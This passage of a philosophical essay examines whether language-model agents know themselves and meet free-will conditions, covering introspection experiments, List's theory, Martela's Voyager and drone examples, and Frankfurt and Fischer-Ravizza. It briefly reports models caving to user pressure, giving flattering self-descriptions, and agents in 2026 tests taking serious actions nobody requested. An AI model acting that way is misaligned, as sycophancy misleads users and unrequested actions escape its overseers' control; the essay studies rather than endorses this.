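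1. They recorded how Llama 70B, a model from Meta, responded to various prompts, such as a list of animals to continue.
2. They trained Llama to answer questions about its own responses. What would the second letter be? Would the number be odd or even? Would it pick the option that brings in more money?
3. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer the same questions about Llama.
4. They tested both on sets of prompts that they had kept out of the training.

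Neither Llama nor GPT-4o could write out any reasoning before answering. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, although more capable, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to respond more like a third model, without asking it any questions about its new behaviour. Its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

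This is fairly good evidence that the models had some information about themselves that the outsider lacked. But this information helped only with short responses. The models could not beat a simple guess when asked to predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict if Llama would change its answer when the user said "Are you sure?" Llama was correct 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

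Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, internally computing the response they would give and then working out the second letter. This would explain why the models fail on a film review, which is too long to compute before the first word of the prediction. It would also fit Lloyd's picture very well, because the model would predict its decision by making it.

Critics doubt that this amounts to introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the ability appeared only after special training. They also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states, which is different from simulating itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another objection, that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and Llama is most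 similar to itself.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a different comparison. A model writes a sentence and then judges its own "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Other models judge it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models are no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. This is weaker evidence against privileged self-access than it looks, because temperature is normally applied by the software that picks the words, not by the network that computes their probabilities.

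### Later experiments

More recent evidence is mostly against models having self-knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can predict the effect of changing a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 out of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. They also trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict such effects, each on data about itself and on data about the other. In both cases, the other model's predictions were as accurate as the model's own.

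Without special training, even very capable models make surprising mistakes about themselves. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 623, and both got it right. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine trials out of ten and Gemini did so in all ten. Yet when asked to compare the two versions, both models said the change wouldn't affect their answer. Training improved such predictions, but Zeng and colleagues don't think the improvement consistently came from introspection.

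In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked about broader tendencies, such as how often a model gives in to pressure or breaks a rule while using tools. They tested 12 models on nine sets of situations and measured how well predicted rates correlated with actual ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The table shows the averages.

| What the prediction came from | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
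|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |

A model's account of itself predicted its behaviour no better than its account of AI agents in general, and worse than other models' accounts of *themselves*. The most advanced models showed no clear advantage. The only reliable effect of asking about "you" was that the models gave more flattering answers. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour but also changed it, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave.

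Some evidence points the other way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, although models that produce no such reasoning also showed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the overall evidence mixed. Most plausibly, a model can predict a short response that it can compute on the spot, and otherwise relies largely on general knowledge about how AI systems behave.

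A language-model agent that answers no to Lloyd's fourth question is therefore mostly right. But it would probably answer no even if it had never examined itself, because it has learned from text that AI systems are bad at predicting their own behaviour. Zeng and colleagues note that people are also biased when they predict their own behaviour, so the agent's failures don't set it apart from a competent adult.

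It is odd for a test of freedom to require that a decider lack self-knowledge. An agent trained to foresee most of its decisions could warn its user that it tends to give in when someone insists, and ask for a second opinion in such cases. A person who can do this governs herself better than one who can't, and nobody would think she had lost any freedom by learning to predict her decisions.

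## List's three conditions applied to language-model agents

List, a philosopher in Munich, asks how people can best explain what a system does, because its predictability does not determine whether it chooses freely. If the best explanation describes an agent that picks one of several options because of what it wants and believes, he is prepared to say that the system has free will. Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argues that some language-model agents already meet this standard.

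### The three conditions

List proposes a checklist:

1. Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

According to List, a system has free will if it meets all three conditions and lacks it if it fails any of them, though he allows that the conditions may need fine-tuning. They are meant to match what judges look for, so they don't require complete freedom. A judge who holds someone to a contract doesn't ask whether the person could have broken the laws of nature or whether the person controlled everything that formed their character.

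To decide whether a system meets the conditions, List uses Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this definition depends too much on the observer. He treats a successful explanation as evidence that the system really has beliefs and goals, much as the success of theories that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He compares explanatory success to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but isn't the ability itself.

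List has also relaxed the test. In the first version of his paper, from 2024, it had to be "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as a choosing agent. In the August 2025 version, there need only be "good explanatory reasons" to do so. This is easier to satisfy, because there can be good reasons to use an explanation that we could manage without.

In this account, beliefs represent how things are, and desires either represent how things should be or rank different outcomes. Neither definition requires feelings, so neither rules out machines in advance.

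List argues that an agent that meets the first condition more or less automatically meets the second. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for a party assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them based on what he cared about, and chose one as a result. Without the first assumption, the explanation makes no sense. People ask the same kind of question about machines, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction *rather than* stopping.

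But a useful explanation can contain a false assumption. Economists get good results by assuming that consumers have perfectly consistent preferences, which hardly anyone has. So List also has to show that a deterministic system could really have more than one option.

### One rule and two possible futures

List accepts that a program may be deterministic at the level of its binary operations. But he points out that agents appear only in a coarser description, which covers beliefs, goals and options and leaves out nearly everything else. A system with only one possible future at the binary level can have several at the coarser level.

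Suppose an agent has six fine-grained states and has been offered a job. States 1 to 4 count as deliberating, state 5 as accepting and state 6 as refusing. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2. State 1 always leads to state 3 and then state 5, while state 2 always leads to state 4 and then state 6.

| Step | Starting from state 1 | Starting from state 2 | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Deliberating |
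| 1 | 3 | 4 | Deliberating |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | Accepting or refusing |

Nothing random happens in either case. But the coarse description is the same in both until step 2, so up to then it is compatible with either answer.

In symbols, let *f* be the rule that takes each fine state to the next one, and let *c* give the coarse description of each fine state. From a fine state *x*, the only possible next state is *f*(*x*). From a coarse state *S*, the possible next coarse states are

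{*c*(*f*(*x*)) : *c*(*x*) = *S*}

This set has more than one member whenever fine states that share the description *S* lead to states with different descriptions. For "deliberating", the set contains deliberating, accepting and refusing. List calls the possibilities in the description that mentions agents "agential possibilities", and he thinks they are the alternatives that free will requires.

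A critic will say that the agent was in state 3 or state 4 all along, and that "it could accept or refuse" only means nobody has checked which. List can reply that the possibilities don't depend on what anybody knows. Someone who knew the fine state could predict the answer, but deliberating would still lead to accepting in some cases and to refusing in others. He also denies that the coarse description is inferior. In Scientific American's *Free Will Is Real*, he contrasts thinking of people as heaps of interacting particles with thinking of them as agents, and says that nothing so far supports a deterministic picture of psychology.

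This reply works, but it makes the alternatives condition easy to meet. A tossed coin and tomorrow's weather also have several possible futures in any description that people actually use, so the distinction between choosers and coins has to rest mostly on the other two conditions. The reply also won't satisfy anyone who accepts the consequence argument, because in a deterministic world Tim still couldn't have stopped at two martinis given exactly the same physical past.

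List's account handles Danielle and the blond puppy better than the conditional reading does. Her condition is a psychological fact, so it belongs in the coarse description. Every fine state compatible with that description leads to her picking up the black puppy, so she had no alternative.

Kokko, in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, raises the opposite worry, that List allows too much openness. If an agent's beliefs and goals leave it open whether she accepts the job, then the luck argument applies to her again at the level of psychology. Kokko thinks the theory as it stands doesn't address this. The objection seems fair. List can say that the agent's own intention produces whichever answer she gives, but the coarse description in the toy example doesn't explain why she formed one intention and not the other. The explanation is in the fine detail, and List thinks there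 are no agents at that level.

### Luther and the need for alternatives

Perhaps free will doesn't require alternatives. Frankfurt's 1969 example was meant to show that moral responsibility doesn't require them, since Jones decides for himself even though a neurosurgeon would have stopped him from deciding otherwise.

Language-model agents can be in almost the same position. A company can run a second program that monitors an agent and substitutes a refusal if the agent starts to help with a fraud. If the agent refuses without intervention, it could not have ended up helping, yet the refusal still seems to be its own doing. As with Jones, someone who thinks free choice requires alternatives can answer that the agent could at least have *started* to help.

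Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church. People regard this as a free choice even though Luther said he had no alternative. List replies that Luther was able to recant but firmly rejected that option because it would have meant abandoning his values.

It is harder than it seems to explain why Luther had a choice and Danielle didn't. She could not have picked up the blond puppy without losing her aversion, just as he could not have recanted without losing his convictions. If the coarse description includes a person's whole psychology, it may leave neither of them an alternative. List could appeal to his own test, since a good explanation of Luther's answer describes two options that he compared, whereas Danielle could never weigh the blond puppy against the black one. This distinction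 is sensible, but it depends on what each of them could consider, not just on the coarse description.

This dispute has limited bearing on whether machines meet the criterion. If Frankfurt and Dennett are right, an agent needs only intentional agency and causal control. That makes the criterion easier to meet, so nobody can use their examples to argue that a machine fails it.

### Difference-making causes

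The third condition separates actions from things that merely happen in a body, such as digestion. A person controls an action when her mental state is a difference-making cause of it, and List defines this by two counterfactuals, or statements about what would happen if things were different:

1. If the person did not have that mental state, she would not perform the action.
2. If she had that mental state in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

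Suppose a committee member intends to vote yes and raises her arm. Her intention made the difference, because she would have kept her arm down without it and would still have raised it with the same intention in a slightly warmer room or a different chair. If a doctor taps her knee and her leg kicks, no intention to kick made the difference, because the leg would have moved without one.

The definition also explains why List does not treat the exact state of her neurons as the cause. If a few of her brain cells had been in a slightly different state as she raised her arm, that exact brain state would not have existed, but her arm would almost certainly have gone up anyway. The first statement is therefore false of the exact brain state. Her intention is a better candidate because it is present in all these slight variations. List does not deny that physical states of the brain implement the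 intention.

An engineer can test the same two statements on a language-model agent by changing only its goal and running it again, then keeping the goal and varying the circumstances. This would also show whether a reason the agent gives in writing had anything to do with what it did.

Causal control is not very demanding by itself. A thermostat's setting makes the difference to the boiler in this sense, since the boiler stays off if you turn the setting down. Whether the thermostat has control in List's sense depends on whether there is good reason to call that setting a desire.

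### How Voyager operates

Martela's main example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The game has no fixed goal. Players wander through a large landscape, gather materials and make tools, starting with wood and working up to stone, iron and diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe how their agent plays without human intervention. Most of the work is done by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in a repeating cycle:

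1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt contains the general aim of "discovering as many diverse things as possible" and a warning not to choose anything too hard yet. It also lists what Voyager is carrying, what is nearby, how healthy and hungry it is, and which tasks it has already completed or failed.
2. Voyager retrieves the five most relevant programs from its library of skills, and GPT-4 writes a new program for the task.
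3. The program runs in the game. Voyager receives any error messages, along with reports such as that it needs two more planks before it can make sticks.
4. A separate GPT-4 agent judges whether Voyager has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to do.
5. If Voyager has failed, GPT-4 revises the program and tries again. If it has succeeded, Voyager stores the program in the library and asks for another task. It also asks for another task if it is still stuck after four rounds.

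Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents that Wang and colleagues tested. It was the only one to make a diamond tool, though in just one of three runs.

### Voyager and the three conditions

Voyager arguably meets the first condition. Its designers wanted an agent that, in a desert, would learn to gather sand and cactus before iron. A natural explanation of this behavior mentions what the agent is trying to find and what it takes to be nearby. Voyager also adjusts to new information. GPT-4 once wrote a program to make an "acacia axe", learned from an error message that the game has no such item, and rewrote the program to make a wooden axe.

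Some of what Voyager does doesn't need this kind of explanation. For example, it may give up on a task simply because it has used up its four rounds. A counter in ordinary code tracks those rounds, and saying that Voyager had become discouraged would add nothing to the explanation.

Voyager has alternatives in the sense that many tasks are open to it at any moment and GPT-4 picks one. Chance has little effect on the choice, because Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for every step except proposing tasks, where they used 0.1 to encourage variety. An incompatibilist would conclude that Voyager has almost no freedom. On List's account, the low randomness doesn't matter, because a coarse description such as "in a desert, with a stone pickaxe, looking for new things" leaves open whether Voyager will go for the sand or the cactus.

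Causal control is the easiest of the three to check, because Voyager's current task is a piece of text that the designers can read and change. If the task were to make a pickaxe instead of a shovel, GPT-4 would write a different program. If the task were still to make a shovel but Voyager had run out of sticks, the program would make sticks first and then the shovel. Both counterfactuals are true in ordinary cases, though not in every case, since programs sometimes fail, as people's intentions do.

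List holds that free will belongs to the whole choosing system and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person has free will but her brain, considered as an organ, does not. In Voyager's case, that system would include a database as well as GPT-4, because the skill library and the record of completed tasks are stored outside the language model and affect what Voyager does next.

### Spitenik and Martela's verdict

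Martela's other example is Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes it as having the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. Such a drone has the goal of killing a particular person. It has alternatives, since it can usually approach from several directions or wait. Its goal also controls what it does, because it would fly somewhere else if its operators gave it a different target. Anyone trying to stop it would benefit from considering what it is looking for and what it would do if the target stayed indoors.

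Spitenik is weaker evidence than Voyager because it is invented and behaves however the story requires. It still shows that passing the test does not depend on being good or harmless.

In the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela concludes that ascribing goals, alternatives and effective intentions is the "best (and only viable)" way to explain both agents. It is plausibly the best way to explain much of what Voyager does, but "only viable" is too strong because Voyager's designers can explain some of its behaviour from the code and the prompts.

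He calls what the agents have *functional* free will, meaning that an observer has to assume they choose freely to understand and predict them. He doesn't claim that they have *physical* free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold* describes physical free will as somehow escaping physical determinism, which humans can't do either.

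List, whose theory Martela uses, rejects this division between functional and physical free will. He worries that it makes functional free will sound like a lesser version of something better. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no separate physical kind that a machine could lack, and he would just say "free will". He and Martela may well agree on all the facts about Voyager, but List is more cautious about the verdict. He says he aims to set out the criterion, not to settle whether any current system meets it.

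List and Martela agree that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. List thinks great apes probably have free will, but that responsibility also requires moral understanding, which non-human animals largely lack. Aalto University said in its announcement of Martela's paper that responsibility may move from the developer to the agent. Martela was more careful in an interview with ZME Science, where he compared AI to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible. He said the developer of a drone would likewise still carry the main responsibility.

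### Why not the chess program?

The chess program looks like a clear example of choosing, and McCarthy credited it with a very small amount of free will. List finds this conclusion counterintuitive and tries to avoid it.

List points out that the program can also be described as a set of possible states, the positions on the board, and a fixed function that takes each position to exactly one next position. This description doesn't mention goals or options, and he thinks it explains the program's behaviour equally well. A thermostat is also easy to explain as a mechanical device, without saying it "believes" the room is cold. He ascribes free will only where the description in terms of choice is clearly superior, so neither the program nor the thermostat qualifies.

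This is convincing for the thermostat but much less so for the chess program. There are far too many chess positions for anyone to write out the function as a list. The only practical way to state it is that the program plays whichever move scores highest, which brings the goal and the options back in. List concedes in a footnote that someone might argue this. A person playing against the program will also predict it far better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by thinking about its circuits.

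List says that if an AI system is so complex that other kinds of explanation are practically infeasible, we should treat it as we treat people. Complexity alone isn't enough for free will, since the weather is extremely complex but attributing goals to it doesn't help explain it. A machine also would not necessarily lose its agency if researchers found out how it works, because List treats explanations only as evidence. Similarly, neuroscientists could learn much more about how the brain produces speech without showing that people don't mean what they say.

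A strong chess program probably meets the conditions, but only within chess. List could accept this without much difficulty, since he allows that systems differ in how rich their agency is.

### Inconsistent answers and stable beliefs

A language model's answer to whether a claim is true may change with the wording of the question. Critics conclude that the model has no beliefs and is a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it just produces text that statistically fits the prompt. If they are right, a language-model agent fails the first condition.

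List answers with an argument from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for predicting text well, whether or not the text is true. But an accurate picture of the world helps with many predictions, so training might produce something like beliefs as a by-product. Whether it has is largely an empirical question. List also cites the AI researchers Gurnee and Tegmark, who found representations of space and time inside language models. These representations stayed much the same when the wording of the prompt changed, and individual artificial neurons reliably encoded coordinates such as a place's location.

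This is good evidence against the view that there is nothing inside a model except word statistics, but it concerns only a small part of what an agent needs. A model can represent where New York is without wanting anything, and intentional agency requires goals as well. (Experiments that measure models' preferences bear on this more directly.)

Giving a model memory and tools helps with consistency. Voyager stores its inventory and its record of past tasks outside GPT-4 and includes them in every new prompt for a task, so it doesn't forget between tasks that it has already made a stone shovel. If beliefs are states that represent how things are and guide what the system does, that record is a fairly good candidate for a belief, even if GPT-4 would give different answers to the same question about politics.

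### Acting only when prompted

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that machines like self-driving cars do not act on their own. People start, supervise and manage what these machines do, so he thinks we should see the machines' agency as part of "human–robot collaborations". Van Lier makes a similar case about language models in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*. She wants to call something an "agent" only if some things are *up to* it, and questions whether language models meet that condition.

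List replies that his claim is about what a system does while it is active. A system that needs a prompt may be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. Some tasks also keep a system active for long periods. He imagines a military drone that monitors a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody defined in advance, and he thinks it would be natural to say that the drone takes the initiative.

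People also do many things only because somebody asked. A plumber comes when a customer phones, but she still chooses how to fix the leak. A request limits which goals an agent has but can leave it plenty of choice about how to pursue them. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that AI agents are now in roughly this position, since people mostly specify the final goal and the agents work out the intermediate goals and the plans.

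An agent's intermediate goals can go well beyond the request. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents in their own tests had taken serious actions nobody had asked for. A person had started the process in these cases, but it is hard to argue that a person manages everything such an agent does.

An agent may also do things when it has no task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports "spontaneous meta-cognitive patterns", meaning thinking about thinking. But someone has to decide to leave a program running without a task, so this wouldn't persuade a critic who insists that the agent start entirely by itself. People can't meet that demand either, since nobody causes their own birth. Nyholm's point is much stronger if it concerns responsibility, because the people who start and supervise a machine remain obvious candidates for blame however much it chooses.

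### Does free will require consciousness?

List's three conditions for free will don't require a conscious chooser, which many people will feel is the most important thing. He treats consciousness and free will as separate. Something is conscious if it has experiences from its own point of view, while other people can establish from outside whether it has free will as he defines it. He supports the separation with two imaginary cases. A philosophical zombie, which behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, could meet all three conditions. A machine that passively underwent experiences and controlled nothing would be conscious without having free will.

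The zombie case won't convince anyone who thinks that a being without experiences couldn't really want anything. Companies are a more familiar example. Economists explain what a company does by its goals and options, and List has argued elsewhere that organised groups can have free will. Hardly anyone believes that a company has experiences beyond those of its staff. A critic can correctly reply that a company's goals depend on conscious people, which leaves the case of machines undecided.

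*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a reply to List by two philosophers of science in Tehran. They agree that his conditions are necessary but deny that they are sufficient, and they distinguish three levels: functional autonomy, strong free will and moral responsibility. On their account, a system with strong free will must be able to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. They hold that this requires both consciousness and emotions such as resentment and gratitude, which the British philosopher Peter Strawson made central to responsibility. They argue that current AI systems have neither consciousness nor such emotions.

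The requirement about ultimate goals is serious. Voyager can drop a task, but it can't decide that discovering things is pointless, because the general aim is in every prompt. The link to consciousness is less clear. A system could in principle notice that two of its goals conflict, examine which one fits better with its other values, and drop the other. It isn't obvious that any of these steps would require it to feel something. Resentment seems more relevant to whether we should blame an agent than to whether it can choose.

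### Grading systems by degree

List allows that free will may come in degrees, since a system can have more or less agency, a wider or narrower range of options, and more or less control over what it does. A single scale would be misleading, because a system can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The philosopher Leonard Dung has proposed profiling each AI system on several dimensions: how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it can plan over long periods, and how far it acts for reasons.

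Chai and Railton propose a similar profile with seven capacities. In their view, even a sponge larva has a low but real profile, because it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a good place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path in the current but would have no profile. The table gives rough judgements of four systems on the seven capacities.

| Capacity | Thermostat | Chess program | Voyager | Competent adult |
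|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representing the world, itself and its options | One temperature | The whole board, nothing else | Its inventory, health and surroundings | Very wide |
| Having goals | One, which the user sets | One, permanently fixed | Sets its own tasks under a fixed aim | Can revise even her main goals |
| Estimating how good each option is | None | Precise, within chess | Rough, in words | Wide-ranging but often wrong |
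| Selecting an action | A single switch | Picks the best score | Picks a task and writes a program | Picks among very different kinds of action |
| Planning and monitoring itself | None | Many moves ahead | Short programs, with a check for success | Plans over years |
| Learning from results | None | Usually none during a game | Stores programs that work | Throughout life |
| Doing all this without outside control | Very high for what little it does | High during a game | High once someone has started it | High, with help from others |

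The thermostat does best in the last row, which is close to operational autonomy, and worst almost everywhere else. The chess program estimates its options better than any person can, but only in chess. Voyager does better than the chess program at learning and at choosing its own tasks. Which of the two is freer overall depends on how much weight someone gives each row, and that depends on why they are asking. An insurer who wants to know how long a machine can safely run unattended will care about different rows from a court that wants to know whether the machine understood what it was doing.

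List's critics and Martela disagree about the second row. According to ScienceBlog, Martela accepts that AI agents may have less freedom than people over their overarching purposes but considers this a difference of degree. The Tehran philosophers take it to separate functional autonomy from strong free will. Martela's view fits people better, because they also vary widely in how far they question their deepest aims. A soldier who had never doubted his loyalty to his country would do poorly in that row, but a court would still treat him as a competent adult.

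## Robots whose values were given by a designer

Voyager explores Minecraft because Wang and colleagues wrote that aim into its prompts. Whether this alone makes its choices unfree depends on the theory of freedom one accepts. On a structural theory, freedom depends only on how an agent is organised when it acts, so a designer could build a free agent by getting the organisation right. On a historical theory, freedom also depends on how the agent came to have its values, and the designer's part in that history may rule out freedom from the start.

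### Caring which desire wins

Harry Frankfurt, who devised the 1969 example behind Jones and the neurosurgeon, proposed a structural theory in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about desires, such as wishing you didn't want to smoke. For Frankfurt, a person's will is the desire that moves her to act. She has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

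Second-order volitions are a special kind of second-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better. But he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

Frankfurt calls an agent with no second-order volitions a wanton, and he explains the idea with addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. She wants to act on the desire to refrain, but the craving is too strong. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* describes her as powerless to change her own will, which is why it isn't free. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on.

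Notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's view that a person exercises free will in "securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions". The person must bring about this conformity himself, so conformity by luck doesn't count.

Frankfurt thought animals and very young children were wantons, but added that a wanton can reason extremely well about how to get what he wants. A chess program is rather like such a wanton, because it searches many moves ahead but has no attitude towards its aim of winning.

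To pass Frankfurt's test, a robot would need attitudes towards its own motives, and those attitudes would have to influence which motive it acts on. Suppose a company has trained a language-model agent both to be accurate and to please its users. A user insists on a wrong answer, and the agent gives in. Afterwards it apologises and writes that it wishes it cared less about approval. If it apologises only out of habit, the agent is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. But if, because of what it wrote, it starts asking a second program to check its answers whenever a user insists, it looks much more like an unwilling addict who has found a way to stop.

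The American philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, so it isn't clear why they should count as more truly the person's own. The objection has some force for machines, since an engineer can always add another program that supervises the first. If one thermostat adjusts another's setting, for example, the pair still doesn't care about its motives as a person can.

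Frankfurt's test also does not depend on where an agent's second-order volitions came from. He held that someone who wholeheartedly endorses her desires can be responsible for acting on them even if another person deliberately gave her those desires.

### Receptivity, reactivity and ownership

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza combine a structural condition with a historical one. They agree with Frankfurt that Jones can be responsible even though he had no alternative. They therefore consider only the mechanism that actually produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask how it would respond to different reasons. They set aside the neurosurgeon's device because it played no part in producing Jones's action.

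Responding to reasons has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require much more of the first than of the second:

- Receptivity must be *regular*. The agent has to recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand, and some of the reasons must be moral. Someone who would skip a basketball game if the ticket cost $1,000, but sees no reason to skip it at $2,000, doesn't have this capacity.
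- Reactivity can be *weak*. There need only be one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason.

Fischer and Ravizza call the combination moderate reasons-responsiveness. They set the second requirement low because weak-willed people are still responsible. A gambler who knows he should go home but stays at the table deserves criticism, and the fact that he often ignores good reasons would be an odd excuse. Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. The philosopher Alfred Mele doubts this. He describes a man with such severe agoraphobia that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave the house if it were on fire. The man meets the low requirement, so he counts as responsible for missing the wedding, which seems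 harsh.

This part of the test is easier to apply to robots than to people, since an engineer can run the same program many times and change only the reasons. Suppose an office asks an agent to delete some old files. The agent should stop if it finds a note that a court has ordered the office to keep the files, or if it finds that they are a hospital's only copy of its patient records. If it stops for the court order but not for the patient records, or if it stops because one file mentions a tennis court, its receptivity isn't regular. To test its reactivity, the engineer checks whether it stops once it has recognised a good reason to. A chess program recognises reasons in a regular pattern, but none of them are moral, so it fails the test.

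Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that reasons don't guide what language models write, because a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs, learned from data, fully describes how they operate. This doesn't show that the models ignore reasons. A complete description of a person's nerve cells wouldn't mention reasons either, but she might still stop deleting files because she found a court order forbidding it. Keshet's claim that random sampling is not choice is more defensible, and few people who credit machines with free will would disagree with it.

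The historical condition requires the mechanism to be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make their ordinary deliberation their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. A child learns that her choices affect the world and comes to accept that others can fairly blame or praise her for them. She must also base these beliefs appropriately on evidence, such as what happened when she hit her brother. If scientists secretly replaced her deliberation with signals from a device, she would act from a mechanism she had never taken responsibility for.

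A company could quickly train a robot to announce that it takes responsibility for its decisions. That wouldn't satisfy Fischer and Ravizza, who say that a person has not formed her view of herself appropriately if someone implanted it electronically. A robot might do better if it had worked out from experience that its decisions hurt people and that their complaints were fair. It would also need memory. Keshet says that language models don't own their outputs as commitments, which seems right about a chatbot that forgets every promise when the conversation ends, but less clearly right about an agent that records its promises, consults the record and keeps them.

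### Hakli and Mäkelä's argument

People who deny that robots can be responsible often name something robots lack, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer. Roboticists then promise to build it into later models. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) avoid this exchange by imagining robots that are conscious, have emotions, think critically about their values and adopt the ones that reasons best support. They argue that even these robots may not be autonomous, because autonomy also depends on how the robots acquired these features.

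The idea comes from Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that many other things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth those values and wipe out any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann. When she examines her new values, she approves of them as fully as Ann approves of hers.

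Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two women now have the same psychology in every relevant respect, only their histories can explain the difference. A purely structural theory implies that either both are autonomous or neither is.

However, much of what seems wrong in Beth's case is that she lost values she had worked out for herself, and a new robot has none to lose. Mele describes a similar case, in which a devil creates an agent from nothing and gives it values it can't shed. He calls these values *compelled*, even though the agent had no earlier judgement for the devil to override. In his sense, a value is compelled if the agent's psychology prevents her from doing anything to shed or greatly weaken it, and she didn't arrange this herself.

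Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots:

1. A robot must have some goal or preference to do anything at all, even to learn. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, they identify this goal with the reward function, the rule that sets the rewards.
2. Engineers install the goal before the robot has any control over its own mind.
3. The robot can't shed the goal.
4. So the goal is compelled.
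5. An agent doesn't authentically possess a compelled goal.
6. So the robot isn't autonomous in respect of this goal, which undermines its responsibility for whatever it does because of it.

Hakli and Mäkelä contrast a robot whose values were given by a designer with a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, the son begins to feel uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. This story is believable about a person, but Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether we can even imagine a robot getting bored with factory work and taking up mathematics.

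In a later article, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä reject other philosophers' suggestion that a robot could bear part of the responsibility for what it does together with people. They argue that if a robot can't be a moral agent, it can't be partly responsible either. They also acknowledge that the people who design and use a machine that learns often can't predict or control what it does, so it may be hard to hold those people responsible. If the robot isn't responsible either, perhaps nobody is. This is a practical difficulty for courts and victims, but it doesn't show that the robot is responsible.

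### Ernie and Professor Plum

Brainwashers and devils are far from normal human life. Two well-known arguments that Hakli and Mäkelä don't use involve manipulation that is much closer to it. One is the zygote argument, which Mele set out in *Free Will and Luck* (2006).

A goddess named Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she can work out what will follow from anything she does. She puts together a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman named Mary. It grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control and thinks clearly about his values. Thirty years later he deliberates, decides what it would be best to do and does it, which brings about the event Diana wanted. The argument then runs:

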